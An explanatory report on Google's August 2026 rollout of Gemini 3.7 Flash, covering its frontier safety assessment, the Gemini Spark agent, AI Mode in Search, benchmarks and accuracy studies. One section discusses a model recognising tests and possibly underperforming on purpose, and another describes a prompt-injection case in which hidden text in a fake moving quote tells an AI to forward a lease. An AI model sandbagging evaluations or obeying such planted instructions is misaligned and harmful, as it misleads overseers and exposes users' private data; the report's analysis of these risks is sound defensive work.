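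If a model reaches a critical level, Google must write a safety case, a reasoned argument that its safeguards keep the risk acceptable, and an internal governance body must approve it before the public release. The framework also recommends stronger protection against model theft. For misuse risks, the recommended standard is now "Security Level 2+", which adds defences against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter review, counts this new standard as one of the two main changes in April.

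Google can still release a model that reaches a critical level if it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and it may take into account whether other companies already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards. A model that reaches neither a tracked nor a critical level needs no safety case, so whether one is required depends on how Google classifies the model. Google DeepMind acknowledges that these assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

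Google did not fully assess 3.6 Flash. It relied on its results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, then its most capable model overall, and did additional testing only for cyberattacks. It did assess 3.7 Flash in full. The card gives no reason, but under the framework a revised model needs a new assessment if its abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case for releasing it. Google may have thought the August improvements could be that large. In September it cleared 3.8 Flash based on the 3.7 Flash results, after finding no material increase in the relevant abilities. Any mistake in the August assessment could also affect 3.8 Flash.

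### Weapons and cyberattacks

The CBRN levels are based on "uplift", the extra help a model gives compared with a world without generative AI. A model reaches the critical level if its uplift to people with low to medium resources adds to the expected harm on a severe scale.

Google had experts try to get such help from 3.7 Flash in two scenarios. On average, the experts did modestly better than people using the web. But some got accurate and usable information for every stage of both scenarios, so Google judged that the model had reached the alert threshold. It placed the model below the critical level because the average scores were modest and experts had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details.

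An average can hide the most worrying results. If two of ten experts succeeded completely and the others got nowhere, the average would be low, yet the model would have given dangerous help to two people. An attacker can also keep trying and needs to succeed only once. In Google's favour, experts can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, which most people could not do, and experts who can do this probably need the model's help least. But a trained biologist with little money could still belong to the low-resource group that the framework describes.

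Google also ruled out the lower, tracked level "with reasonable confidence". It wrote that the model was strong in some areas of theory but lacked the practical depth to complete the most important paths to harm. This is hard to reconcile with the experts' success in obtaining usable information for every stage. The most likely explanation is that the model cannot supply the whole path by itself but can fill gaps for someone who already knows what to ask. Google may also have used different scenarios for the two levels. The card does not specify the scenarios, the number of experts, their scores or the score that would have counted as reaching the critical level. The alert is reasonable given the results as Google describes them, but the card alone does not show how close the model came to the critical level.

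The card gives even less detail on cyberattacks. A model reaches the critical level if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale. 3.7 Flash reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, and the card does not explain the judgment. Earlier Gemini 3 models had also reached the cyber alert threshold. The July card mentions no earlier CBRN alert, which suggests that the August CBRN alert may have been the first for the series.

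Google released 3.7 Flash with updated safeguards against misuse in both areas, which it said would still permit beneficial uses, in line with its programmes for biological and computer security. Under the framework, such safeguards can include extra safety training, monitoring, action against accounts, identity checks and fixes for jailbreaks (requests worded to get around a model's restrictions). Google does not say in the card which of these it changed or how well they withstood attack, and it lists resistance to jailbreaks among the areas it is still working to improve.

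### Manipulation and AI research

A model reaches the critical level for harmful manipulation if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. In studies with human participants, one-on-one conversations with 3.7 Flash had some influence on what people believed and did, but the model stayed below the alert threshold. Google cautioned that its studies may not have brought out the model's full ability and that a malicious user could hold such conversations on a large scale. In its framework, Google calls the critical level exploratory because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage.

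There are two critical levels for AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost. 3.7 Flash did not reach the alert threshold for either level because it could complete individual programming tasks but could not link them into a whole research project without human help. This is consistent with its low score on Terminal-Bench 3.0.

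### A model that can recognise a test

A model reaches the tracked level for misalignment when it has enough situational awareness and enough stealth that Google can no longer rule out the model seriously undermining human control. Situational awareness is the ability to discover and use facts about where the model is running and what it is doing there. Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight.

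Google DeepMind found that 3.7 Flash has more situational awareness than Gemini 3.1 Pro and about the same level of stealth. The model can detect when it is being tested, but it cannot get around the testers' restrictions. Google therefore placed it below the tracked level.

Recognising a test makes the other results harder to interpret, although it is not misconduct. A model that recognises a test might follow the rules more carefully than it does in ordinary use, which would make the content-safety scores too favourable. It might also underperform in tests of dangerous abilities, leading Google to underestimate them. The scores could also be too unfavourable, since a model may behave less carefully in a situation it classifies as artificial than in a real one.

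The card does not report that 3.7 Flash did any of these things. Its unchanged level of stealth is some reassurance, but a model can answer badly on purpose without getting around any restriction. The model might also recognise the stealth tests as tests. By October Google was reporting on the problem explicitly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), about a later model, includes a section called "Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of CBRN risks.

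Evidence from actual use is less affected by this problem. The framework lets Google judge the AI research levels partly by how much its own work has sped up, which does not depend on how a model behaves in a test. It also provides for monitoring after release, so Google could revise an assessment if customers misused the model.

### The separate report and the missing product

In the version of the card stored on 15 August, Google promised that a separate Frontier Safety Framework report on 3.7 Flash would follow "shortly". The version stored on 3 September links to that report, and all the safety scores and verdicts in the card are unchanged. Google had issued a report of this kind for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

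The card's list of products also stayed the same. It includes Gemini Spark and Google's services for developers and businesses, but not AI Mode, where Google made the model available on 14 August. The card for 3.8 Flash does list AI Mode, so Google does not always leave it out. It may be missing here because Google wrote the list for the release on 13 August and never updated it.

Both kinds of test assess the model in general. The card does not separately report whether Spark resists prompt injection (hidden text meant to give an agent orders), whether it reliably asks before acting, or how often the model gives wrong answers in Search.

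## 13 August 2026: Gemini Spark switches to the new model

On 13 August Google moved Gemini Spark to Gemini 3.7 Flash. Subscribers did not have to install or approve anything. Spark was at first the only way for consumers to use the new model, according to Thurrott's *Google Launches Gemini 3.7 Flash Model*. The switch was easy to miss because, as of 25 August, the newest entry in Google's public list of changes to Spark was still from 17 July.

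Subscribers could not choose the model. Google's instructions for Spark describe settings for apps, schedules and browser data, but no model menu. In an Android Authority review, *Gemini Spark is almost a dream AI assistant*, Singh (2026) complained that users were "stuck with" whichever Gemini model was the latest. Recurring jobs that people had set up in July presumably moved to the new model too.

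### How Spark handles a task

Google has not published Spark's internal design, but its help pages describe what the user sees and controls at each stage. An office manager might type, "Gather the files on our office move, update the status document and draft an email to the team." Google said in its announcement that Spark would do these three kinds of task more efficiently with 3.7 Flash.

The manager switches from the ordinary chat to Spark in the Gemini app, and can attach files from the computer or Google Drive. The model then works out a plan, which might be to search Drive and Gmail, compare what it finds with the status document, rewrite the outdated parts and draft the email. A side panel, which Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* calls the work panel, lists completed, current and planned steps, along with the files that Spark has read or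 changed. The manager can correct the plan at any time by typing in the same thread.

Spark gathers the files through Connected Apps, the services that the manager has allowed Gemini to use. The model chooses the search terms, perhaps "office move" or the name of the moving company. The software around it runs the search in the manager's account and returns the results, and the model decides which ones to open. Since 13 July, Spark has been able to read several sources at the same time. The software limits which accounts the model can access, but if Drive contains two budgets for the move, the software wouldn't stop the model from opening the older one.

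Spark can open a remote browser to find information that isn't in any connected app, such as delivery times that the moving company posts only on its website. The browser runs on Google's computers, not the manager's laptop. Spark can also write a short program to add up the invoices and run it on a remote computer. Google keeps the data from the browser and the remote computer for later sessions, including the cookies that keep the browser signed in to websites. The manager can delete this data in the settings.

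Spark edits the status document next. It can also edit spreadsheets and presentations, and the model writes the new text. If the manager shares the document with colleagues, Spark has to show the planned edits and get approval before making them. Google does not list that rule for private files, though it says Spark generally asks before changing a user's data.

Google Tasks, a to-do list app, is an exception. Spark can change or delete many private to-do items at once without asking, according to Google's list of supported actions, which 9to5Google's *Gemini Spark rolling out to Google AI Pro users in the US* reproduced in July. The office manager would be wise to word a request such as "clear my old to-dos" carefully.

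Spark then saves the email as a draft in Gmail. It should not send the message without the manager's confirmation. Finally, it reports what it has done and links to the changed document. There is no general undo button, so a manager who dislikes an edit has to follow the link and reverse it in Google Docs.

The model also determines when the work is finished, and the software enforces the limits. A user can have at most 15 tasks running at a time, and complex requests use more of the subscription's allowance than simple ones.

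### Skills and Schedules

The manager may want the same job done every week, with the same headings in the document and the same tone in the email. A Skill stores these instructions so the user doesn't have to repeat them. In its July launch post for Australia, Google suggested asking Spark to write a style guide based on the last 50 emails a person wrote and save it as a Skill called "ghostwriter". Spark would then use the guide whenever it drafted an email for that person.

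A Skill is mostly ordinary text. Google Cloud's *Create and manage skills* describes the version for Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for businesses, as a package built around one file of written instructions. The package can also contain scripts, other files and background information. Users can select a Skill in Spark by typing a slash and its name, or let the model choose, and the model can combine several in one task. The office manager might have one Skill for status reports and another for emails. Any mistake in a Skill will recur each time Spark uses it, so a bad instruction does more harm there than in a single request.

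A Schedule tells Spark when to start. Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* describes three types:

- by time, such as every Friday at 4 pm
- by email, such as whenever a message from the moving company arrives
- by topic, such as whenever the news reports a transport strike in the city

The software starts a job at a set time without any judgment by the model. A Gmail filter can trigger an email Schedule based on a message's sender or subject, but the model still has to interpret the message in the context of the project. Google doesn't explain how much of the topic monitoring depends on the model.

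Schedules do not always run on time. When Google added topic tracking in June, it promised in *Gemini Spark updates* that Spark could react to events "in real time" and deliver match highlights the moment a game ended, but on its help page it advises against using Spark for urgent jobs, such as buying tickets the moment they go on sale. Heavy traffic can delay a Schedule, and a Schedule will not run at all if the user has reached the subscription's limit or already has 15 tasks running. A user can have 50 active Schedules. Each stays in the time zone where the user created it, so the manager's Friday report would arrive at an odd hour on a trip abroad.

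### What Google said would improve

Google promised that Spark would use tools better in Workspace apps such as Gmail, Calendar, Drive and Docs, be more accurate, and produce better output in complex jobs that combine several Skills. For the office manager, better tool use would mean that Spark finds the right files and edits the right part of the document. Greater accuracy would mean fewer wrong dates and sums, and better output would mean a status report and an email that follow both Skills without much correction.

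Google published no measurement of Spark itself before or after the switch. It could have tested both models on the same few hundred tasks in test accounts and counted how many each completed correctly, and it may well have done so privately. It also did not disclose how much thinking Spark allows the model at each step, which affects quality.

The nearest public evidence is the set of office-work and computer-use tests in the model card from Google DeepMind. None of them uses Spark.

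| Test | What it measures | 3.7 Flash | 3.6 Flash | Sonnet 5 | Terra | Muse Spark 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 30.4% | 17.0% | 10.7% | 23.6% | — |
| GDP.pdf | Understanding complex PDF documents | 34.0% | 22.0% | 28.0% | 24.7% | 16.0% |
| OSWorld-2.0 | Operating a computer | 47.9% | 33.8% | — | 50.2% | — |
| Agent's Last Exam | Tasks on a computer desktop | 26.3% | 24.2% | 33.3% | 28.0% | — |
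| GDPval-AA v2 (Elo score) | Professional knowledge work | 1525 | 1422 | 1598 | 1578 | 1628 |
| Harvey LAB-AA | Complex legal work | 90.7% | 85.1% | 90.1% | 85.2% | — |

AutomationBench is probably the closest to the office manager's request, because it tests whole workflows. 3.7 Flash scored almost twice as high as the old model and well above Sonnet 5 and Terra. The tasks are private, which lowers the risk that a model saw the answers in training. But if the score is the share of workflows completed, 3.7 Flash still failed about seven in ten.

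GDP.pdf is relevant to the file-gathering stage, since invoices, leases and floor plans often come as PDFs. Here too the new model improved greatly and leads every rival in the table, but its score is still low. Most people's invoices are easier to read than the expert documents in the test, so Spark should fail on ordinary files much less than 66% of the time.

The evidence on computer use is mixed. 3.7 Flash gained 14 points on OSWorld-2.0 and came close to Terra, but on Agent's Last Exam it gained only two points and finished behind both Terra and Sonnet 5. It is therefore hard to tell how much better Spark became at working in a browser. The improvement may matter less for the office manager's job, because Spark can read Gmail and Drive without clicking through their web pages.

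GDPval-AA compares the quality of finished work. 3.7 Flash leads 3.6 Flash by 103 points, which on the usual Elo scale means that its work should win about 64% of comparisons between the two. This is a bigger improvement than in web development, but 3.7 Flash scores below all three rivals. It should win about 42% of comparisons with Terra, 40% with Sonnet 5 and 36% with Meta's Muse Spark. Google therefore did not have the strongest mid-priced model for drafting documents, which may be a large part of what people want from an agent.

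The text of Google's announcement mentions only two of these six tests, AutomationBench and GDP.pdf, and 3.7 Flash beats every listed rival on both. The weaker results are in the model card. Still, the new model beat the old one on all six tests, so Google's claim that Spark became more accurate is probably true, though the size of the improvement is unknown.

### How small errors add up

A model that usually gets each step right can still fail at most long jobs. Suppose, as an illustration, that every AutomationBench task has ten steps, that all ten must succeed, and that a failure in one step does not affect the chance of failure in another. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the whole job succeeds with probability *p*¹⁰. For 3.7 Flash,

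*p*¹⁰ = 0.304, so *p* = 0.304^(1/10) ≈ 0.89.

Each step would succeed about 89% of the time. By the same calculation, 3.6 Flash, which completed 17.0% of the jobs, would get each step right about 84% of the time. A gain of five points per step nearly doubles the share of completed jobs. To complete nine in ten, the model would have to get each step right about 99% of the time.

Shorter jobs are much more likely to succeed. On a job with three steps of the same difficulty, the newer model would succeed about 70% of the time and the older one about 59%. This is a reason to give Spark a few small requests instead of one long one, especially if the user checks each result before making the next request.

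Real jobs don't follow the formula exactly. The tasks in AutomationBench aren't fixed at ten steps, and some steps are far harder than others. An agent can also notice an error and correct it, which raises the success rate. But one error can cause others. If Spark opens the older budget for the office move, it will put the wrong total in the status document and then in the email, even if it carries out every later step correctly.

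The manager can stop such an error by reading the planned edits before approving them, but only if the manager knows the right figure or opens the source file to check it. The work panel helps a little because it lists the files Spark used, and a date or title there may reveal the mistake.

### What could go wrong with mail, files and accounts

Besides honest mistakes, another danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker writes instructions into an email, document or web page and hopes that the model follows them. This can work because the model receives the user's request and the contents of an email as tokens in the same input, and must infer from context which words are instructions and which are only information.

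In the office example, an attacker could send the manager a fake quote from a moving company, with an instruction hidden in white text on a white background. The instruction could be for any AI reading the message to forward the lease to an outside address. The manager would see an ordinary quote, but Spark would read the hidden text when it gathered files about the move. The attacker would need only the manager's email address and a plausible subject line, not a password.

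Google lists similar dangers on its help page. A successful attack could make Spark post private information on a public website, send a user's emails elsewhere or reveal facts from the connected apps. It could also run a harmful program on the remote computer. Google saves files there between sessions, so such a program might keep collecting data after the original task ends. Google therefore advises users to clear the stored code and files.

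*Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that hidden instructions in phone notifications could take over Gemini on Android. That finding concerned the phone assistant and does not show that the same attack would work on Spark.

The possible damage depends on what an agent can access, and Spark's access grew during the summer. Google added Canva, Dropbox, Instacart, OpenTable and Zillow in early July. Users can also connect other services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI models to outside software. On a Mac, Spark can work with local files the user has given it permission to use. Every new connection lets Spark do more chores, but also gives an attacker another place to hide text or another source of private data.

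### Chrome auto browse and saved passwords

The largest extension came on 30 July, two weeks before the model switch, when subscribers in the US could start letting Spark use Chrome on their own computers through a feature called auto browse. 9to5Google's *Gemini Spark can now use Chrome to auto browse* explained that Spark had until then browsed only in the remote browser. Chrome is usually signed in to many of its owner's accounts, and Spark gets access to the same sites.

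Chrome asks the user for permission the first time it connects to Spark, and Spark asks again before each browsing task. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* tells users to review the proposed plan before they start the task. An icon marks the tab in which the agent is working. The user can take over that tab at any time and hand it back later.

If the office manager also wants Spark to schedule a visit from the moving company, whose website requires an account, Google Password Manager can sign in with the manager's permission. Google says it does not share the password with Gemini, so hidden text on a page could not trick the model into revealing it. But once signed in, Spark can read and change things in the account, so an attacker who misleads the model may not need the password.

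If the manager closes the laptop halfway through, Spark may continue in the remote browser. If a website then asks for a sign-in, the job pauses until the manager takes over. In an October version of its main help page, Google added that Spark can offer "Sign in with Google" on sites that support it, again after confirmation.

If the user presses Stop in Chrome's side panel, Gemini stops browsing there but looks for another way to continue the task. It may switch to the remote browser or a different tool, or it may abandon the task. To cancel the whole task, the user must press Stop in Spark's own text box. A user alarmed by what the agent is doing could easily press the wrong button.

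Android Authority's *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* (2026) covered the feature under a sarcastic headline about the wisdom of giving an AI access to one's accounts. The worry is reasonable. Without that access, however, an agent can look up the moving company's prices but cannot book the visit, and the manager has to do the tedious part by hand.

### How far Google's safeguards go

Google's main protection is to have Spark ask the user first. This covers emails, purchases, web forms and changes to the user's data. In Chrome, Spark should also ask before opening sites with highly sensitive financial or health information. Coimbra and Dsilva, who manage the product at Google, wrote that Spark hands payments back to the user to complete, which is a stronger protection than having the user approve a purchase the agent has prepared.

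Other safeguards limit what a misled model can do. Google restricts Spark to websites and actions relevant to the task, so a hidden instruction to open an unrelated site should fail. It also trained or programmed Spark to recognise and refuse certain harmful requests; Google doesn't specify which. Users can disconnect an app at any time and withdraw Gemini's permission to sign in to a particular site. According to TechRadar's *I tried Gemini Spark in Chrome*, Spark works in Chrome only if Safe Browsing, the browser's protection against dangerous websites, is switched on.

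It is unclear how much these protections depend on the model. Google writes that Gemini "is designed to ask", "aims to ask" or "may ask" for confirmation. An attack using hidden text could make Gemini skip this step if the model decides when to ask, but not if fixed software blocks every email until the user clicks a button. Google's list of possible mistakes includes "Completing a purchase or ordering something without your permission", which suggests that at least some of the checks can fail. If the checks depend on the model, the switch could affect security as well as the quality of drafts. A better model might recognise more attacks, but it might also be better at following hidden instructions.

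Confirmation also depends on people reading the requests, and someone who approves twenty harmless ones in a row may stop reading them. In the fake-quote attack, the manager might approve a request to send an email with the lease attached, because the job did involve an email and a lease. A careful reader would notice the unfamiliar address. Asking for approval less often would make each request more noticeable but leave more actions unchecked.

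Google calls Spark "an experimental feature in early development" and describes the user's active supervision as the most important protection. That advice fits poorly with the product's main attraction, which is that it works unattended. In its Australian launch post, Google promised that Spark would get work done "even while you're sleeping". But the help page warns that users may be unable to stop an unintended action if a Schedule runs while they are offline, and tells them not to schedule sensitive tasks. The promise and the warning are compatible only if people limit unattended jobs to chores where a mistake does little harm, such as a news digest.

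Google also tells users on its auto browse page that they are responsible for what Gemini does during a task, "including mistakes and unexpected results like purchases". It also warns there that the agent may click the wrong button, order the wrong quantity or report a job as finished when it isn't. The last error may be the hardest to catch, because a user who trusts the report has no reason to check.

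### Reviews of Spark in use

Singh, who used both Spark and its rival Perplexity Computer extensively, wrote the most useful review from the weeks after the switch. In one task, Singh wanted to complain to Amazon about a defective mattress. Given only the product's name, Spark found the order in Gmail, located a hard-to-find Amazon customer-support address, and drafted the complaint. Singh only had to read it once and press send, and estimated that doing this by hand would have taken at least 15 minutes.

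Like the office manager's task, this one involved searching, gathering facts and writing a draft for approval. It was also short, and Singh, who knew what was wrong with the mattress, could see at a glance whether the email described it correctly.

Singh was less satisfied with how Spark checked its own work. It "let a few defects slip" into its results, so Singh had to review its work in another Google app and ask for corrections. In Singh's experience, Perplexity Computer also made errors but checked its work far more thoroughly. Singh partly blamed the model, finding Google's Flash models less reliable than Claude and ChatGPT at understanding requests. Perplexity can use a different company's model for each part of a job, which Google is unlikely to offer.

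This is weak evidence about 3.7 Flash in particular. Singh does not specify the defects or how often they occurred, and does not compare Spark before and after 13 August. The review appeared on 29 August, so some of Singh's experience may be with the older model. The review does suggest that the switch did not remove the need to check Spark's work, which is consistent with the low scores on AutomationBench.

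TechRadar's reviewer was more enthusiastic, calling Spark in Chrome "the perfect AI" for the boring parts of life online. The article appeared on 5 August, eight days before the switch, so it isn't evidence about the new model, but it shows that at least one user was already pleased with Spark on an older, weaker model. For many simple chores, convenient access to Gmail and Chrome may matter more than a better model.

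Singh made a similar point about Google's own apps, where Spark works without much setup. Outside those apps, Perplexity supported far more professional services, including Salesforce and Microsoft 365. Google's business subscriptions also did not include Spark in August, although Google advertised the largest gains from 3.7 Flash for office work. The office manager in the example would have needed to put the employer's files in a personal Google account or in a folder shared with one, which many employers would not allow.

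Reviews like these are weak evidence about security, since a reviewer who encounters no attack can't tell how well Spark resists one. There appears to be no public independent test of prompt injection against Spark with the new model, and Google has given no figure for how often such attacks succeed. Google also doesn't appear to have publicly answered Singh's criticism. A security firm could measure the risk by planting hidden instructions in emails to its own test accounts, asking Spark to summarise the mail, and counting how often Spark followed the instructions and how often a confirmation request stopped it.

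## 14 August 2026: the model becomes an option in AI Mode

On 14 August, Robby Stein, vice president of product for Google Search, announced on X that Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers could use Gemini 3.7 Flash in AI Mode. The rollout was worldwide but only in English. Google had not mentioned Search when it released the model the day before. According to Search Engine Journal, subscribers had to click the plus icon in the "Ask anything" bar to find the model, which was listed under "Gemini 3 models" next to Auto and Pro.

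Free users could not select the model. Google did not announce it as the default, so AI Mode presumably continued to answer most questions with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the default since May. The language limit also excluded many paying subscribers. AI Mode works in nearly 100 languages, and *Google adds Gemini 3.7 Flash to the AI Mode model picker* (Fernandez, 2026) pointed out that searches in Thai, for example, would not use the new model.

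Some subscribers without access to Spark could probably use 3.7 Flash in Search. A June copy of Google's help page lists the UK, Switzerland and Nigeria among the places where AI Mode offers the Pro option. It is less clear whether subscribers in the EU could use the model, because AI Mode works there but the page doesn't list EU countries for Pro. Stein's "globally" may have had the same exception.

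### Did all of Google Search switch?

Several headlines made the change sound much bigger than it was, including *Google Search AI Mode Now Runs on Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) by BluShark Digital, a marketing agency for law firms. Search Engine Roundtable (2026) wrote in a daily summary that Google Search was "now using" the model, though it also wrote on the same page, more accurately, that the model powered "some queries on AI Mode". *Gemini 3.7 Flash rolling out in Google Search* (Schwartz, 2026) has a similarly broad headline, but its subheading gives the limits. Ordinary search results did not change, and neither did AI Mode for people who left the menu alone, unless Auto had begun using the new model.

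BluShark Digital also claimed, without citing a source, that Google had signalled that 3.7 Flash would replace 3.5 Flash-Lite as the default. But the default Google announced in May was 3.5 Flash, not Flash-Lite, and Stein had not said whether 3.7 Flash would become the default. Google treated the addition to AI Mode as minor news. *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (Google, 2026) presents 3.7 Flash as a model for developers and does not mention its use in Search.

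Google also did not say whether Auto could choose the new model. Auto selects a model to suit the task, according to OnMSFT, which reported on a test of the menu labels in the Chrome browser. If Auto could choose 3.7 Flash in August, some people were getting its answers without picking it. Google's help page still described a menu with only "Fast" and "Pro", so it did not clarify this.

Sources also conflict on whether free users could choose a model. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds Gemini 3.8 Flash To AI Mode* (2026), they get only the default. But Google's help page offers Pro to users in the listed countries up to a daily limit, and suggests a paid plan to those who reach it, which implies that some free users can choose Pro.

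### How AI Mode builds an answer

Suppose a parent asks, "Which museums in Chicago are open after 6 pm on Thursdays, free for children under 12 and accessible by wheelchair? No art museums." AI Mode first has to interpret the question, which sets four conditions. A better model can help at this step, since a weak one might miss the last condition or interpret "free for children" as free for the whole family.

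AI Mode then splits the question into subtopics and searches for them all at once, which Google calls query fan-out. For the museum question, it might search separately for late opening hours, children's ticket prices and wheelchair access. Few web pages cover all four conditions, and a single search for the whole sentence might miss pages that answer only part of it. A better model can choose more useful searches, but Google does not explain whether the model picked in the menu writes them. If another model does, 3.7 Flash can improve only the later steps.

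The pages a search returns depend mostly on Google's search index (its stored copy of the web) and its ranking systems. Google has said that AI Overviews, the AI summaries that appear above ordinary search results, combine a customised Gemini model with its existing ranking systems and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts. AI Mode presumably works similarly, since Google describes it as an expansion of AI Overviews. If a museum's website still lists last winter's opening hours, a better model cannot provide the new ones. At best, its answer can point out to the parent that two pages disagree.

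The model next reads the retrieved text, checks each museum against the conditions and writes the answer. It has to keep similar facts apart, such as the Thursday hours of five museums, and leave out a museum that meets only three conditions. The choice of model probably matters most at this step. Google warns that AI Mode may misinterpret web pages or miss context.

Finally, AI Mode adds links. A linked page may not support the sentence beside it, according to *Google Search* (2026), a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families. The system retrieved the page, but the model may have combined it with other pages or with what it learned in training. For example, a parent who clicks the link next to "open until 8 pm" may find a page about ticket prices. If Google's confidence in an answer is too low, AI Mode may show only a list of links.

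### Why the model has to look things up

A model's knowledge stops at its knowledge cutoff, the date of the newest material in its training data. Google DeepMind gives March 2026 as the cutoff for 3.7 Flash, but says the model's knowledge may end in January 2025 in some domains, as with other Gemini 3 models. When it reached AI Mode, the model's knowledge was therefore about five months out of date in some domains and possibly 19 months in others. Without searching the web, it could give an outdated price for a museum ticket.

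Retrieval fixes this only if the model relies on the page rather than its training data. The newer cutoff should also help a little with searching. A model whose training data includes a museum's new name can search for it directly, while an older model would first have to find the name on a page.

The risk is greatest when the search returns nothing useful on one of the conditions. The model may then fill the gap from its training data, which is more than a year old, and the parent cannot tell which sentences came from that data and which came from a current page.

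### Better instructions and intent?

Stein said the new model was "better at following instructions + understanding your intent". A day earlier, Google had made nearly the same claim about developers' experience, without giving a score for either ability. Google tends to make similar claims when it adds a model to Search, and in December 2025 it promised that Gemini 3 Flash would handle complicated questions "with greater precision".

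Google also published no test of AI Mode's answers with 3.7 Flash, either in its launch post or in the model card. It could have tested this directly by asking each model questions like the one about museums and counting how many of the conditions its answers met.

The agency BluShark Digital relayed impressions from two search marketers. Glenn Gabe found that 3.7 Flash did a "much, much better job" of understanding intent, but he based this on one comparison, which is very little evidence. Gagan Ghotra found that 3.6 and 3.7 Flash gave different top three links, although their answers mentioned mostly the same names. Ghotra's comparison is puzzling because Google had not announced 3.6 Flash for AI Mode. He may have used the Gemini app, or the agency may have got the version wrong.

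Two results in the model card come closer to what AI Mode does. In one test, which involves picking one of eight similar items out of a long conversation, 3.7 Flash scored 97.0%, up from 91.8% for 3.6 Flash, which reduced the shortfall from a perfect score by almost two thirds. The new model should therefore be less likely to mix up two museums' opening hours. But in the test, the right item is always in the text and the model only has to copy it, while web pages can be wrong, contradict each other or leave out the fact the user wants. AI Mode may also give the model far less to read than the test's 128,000 tokens, in which case the older model may already have been good enough.

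On HLE-Verified, the set of expert-level questions, the score rose from 51.2% to 53.6%, which suggests slightly better knowledge and reasoning. Most searches are much easier than these questions and depend more on fresh facts, so a 2.4-point gain is weak evidence of better answers in AI Mode. Both comparisons are also with 3.6 Flash, whereas most AI Mode users had been getting 3.5 Flash.

According to the card, 3.7 Flash may hallucinate (state false things as facts), but the card gives no rate. The Artificial Analysis index, which includes a test of factual knowledge, also doesn't measure how often the model does this when it has search results to draw on.

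### How accurate AI Mode was before the change

Common Sense Media tested AI Mode and AI Overviews between 19 May and 1 July 2026, after Google made 3.5 Flash the default. Its researchers used accounts set up for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old near San Francisco. They recorded more than 2,600 interactions across seven sets of tests and examined over 2,100 links. The table shows their results on factual questions.

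| Kind of question | AI Mode | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers, such as current officeholders or sports records | 90–100% correct | 85–90% correct |
| News from the previous few days | About 75% fully accurate | About 75% fully accurate |
| Questions with a false premise | About 80% rejected | About 50% rejected |

One question with a false premise was about the result of a Senate vote "yesterday" that had never taken place. AI Mode usually responded that there had been no vote. When either feature made mistakes about recent news, they tended to be in the details rather than the general story. During a disease outbreak, for instance, both named the right disease but gave case numbers that did not match the official ones.

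These percentages are rough because the tests of recent facts and false premises used 280 prompts in total, across both features and all the accounts. If the researchers divided them evenly between the features, AI Mode got about 140 prompts for all three rows of the table, so any one figure could be off by ten points through chance. The accounts also had Google's content filter for children on, which may have affected some answers. Common Sense Media gave Google's AI search features its worst overall rating, but mainly because of how they responded to children in danger, not because of these scores.

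The links were less impressive than the answers. Across both features, 29% of them led to Facebook, Reddit, YouTube and other sites where anyone can post. The researchers rated only 30% as high-quality sources, such as government agencies, universities and peer-reviewed research. A better model might ignore a weak page when it writes, but it can only use the pages that the search returns.

Some larger studies cover AI Overviews, which use the same index as AI Mode but give shorter answers. The model may also differ, so the results do not apply directly to AI Mode. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) used an AI model to check 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews against the pages they cited. The cited page supported the claim in 89.0% of cases, did not contain it in 7.0%, and contradicted it in 2.7%. The rest were ambiguous. The researchers estimated that the AI model's checks were right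 95.6% of the time.

### What happened to the links when Google changed models

The AI start-up Oumi tested AI Overviews for the New York Times before and after an earlier model change. It ran 4,326 searches in October, when Gemini 2 answered the hardest questions, and again in February with Gemini 3. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reported that accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. But the share of correct answers that a reader could not confirm from the links also rose, from 37% to 56%.

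Multiplying these figures gives the share of all answers that were both correct and possible to confirm, which fell from about 54% (0.85 × 0.63) with the older model to about 40% (0.91 × 0.44) with the newer one. The newer model was right more often, but its correct answers were harder to check. The same could happen with 3.7 Flash, since a model that knows more can write a correct sentence that none of the retrieved pages contains.

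Google said the study had "serious holes", and *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) gives its objections. The questions came from SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark that Google says contains wrong reference answers, and Oumi used its own AI model to grade Google's. Both criticisms are fair, but the same faults would have affected both rounds, so they cast more doubt on the scores in each round than on the change between rounds. A bigger problem is that Google may have changed its ranking or the way it attaches links in the four months between rounds, and the study cannot separate such changes from the effect of the model.

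### Links change even when the model doesn't

AI Mode can give different links when the same person asks the same question twice. In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) measured how much the links vary. They wrote eight German-language questions on each of four topics, including sporting goods and telecommunications, and put each question to AI Mode and three other services up to ten times. They ran the AI Mode tests on 24 and 25 March, when the default model was still Gemini 3 Flash.

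To compare two answers, the researchers divided the number of sources that both cited by the number of different sources in the two lists together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This measure, called Jaccard similarity, is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if they share nothing. AI Mode averaged 0.32, so a person who repeats a question can expect about half the links to change. For example, if two answers have eight links each and share four, they have 12 different links between them and the similarity is 4/12, or 0.33. The brands named in the text were only slightly more stable, with an average of 0.38.

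The study also tracked the questions daily for about seven weeks. Averaged over all four services, similarity was 0.34 to 0.42 from one day to the next, depending on the topic, and 0.32 to 0.43 within a single day. Waiting a day made almost no difference, so most of the variation must come from chance in how the services search and write rather than from changes on the web.

Ghotra's observation about the top three links therefore proves little. They would often have changed without a new model.

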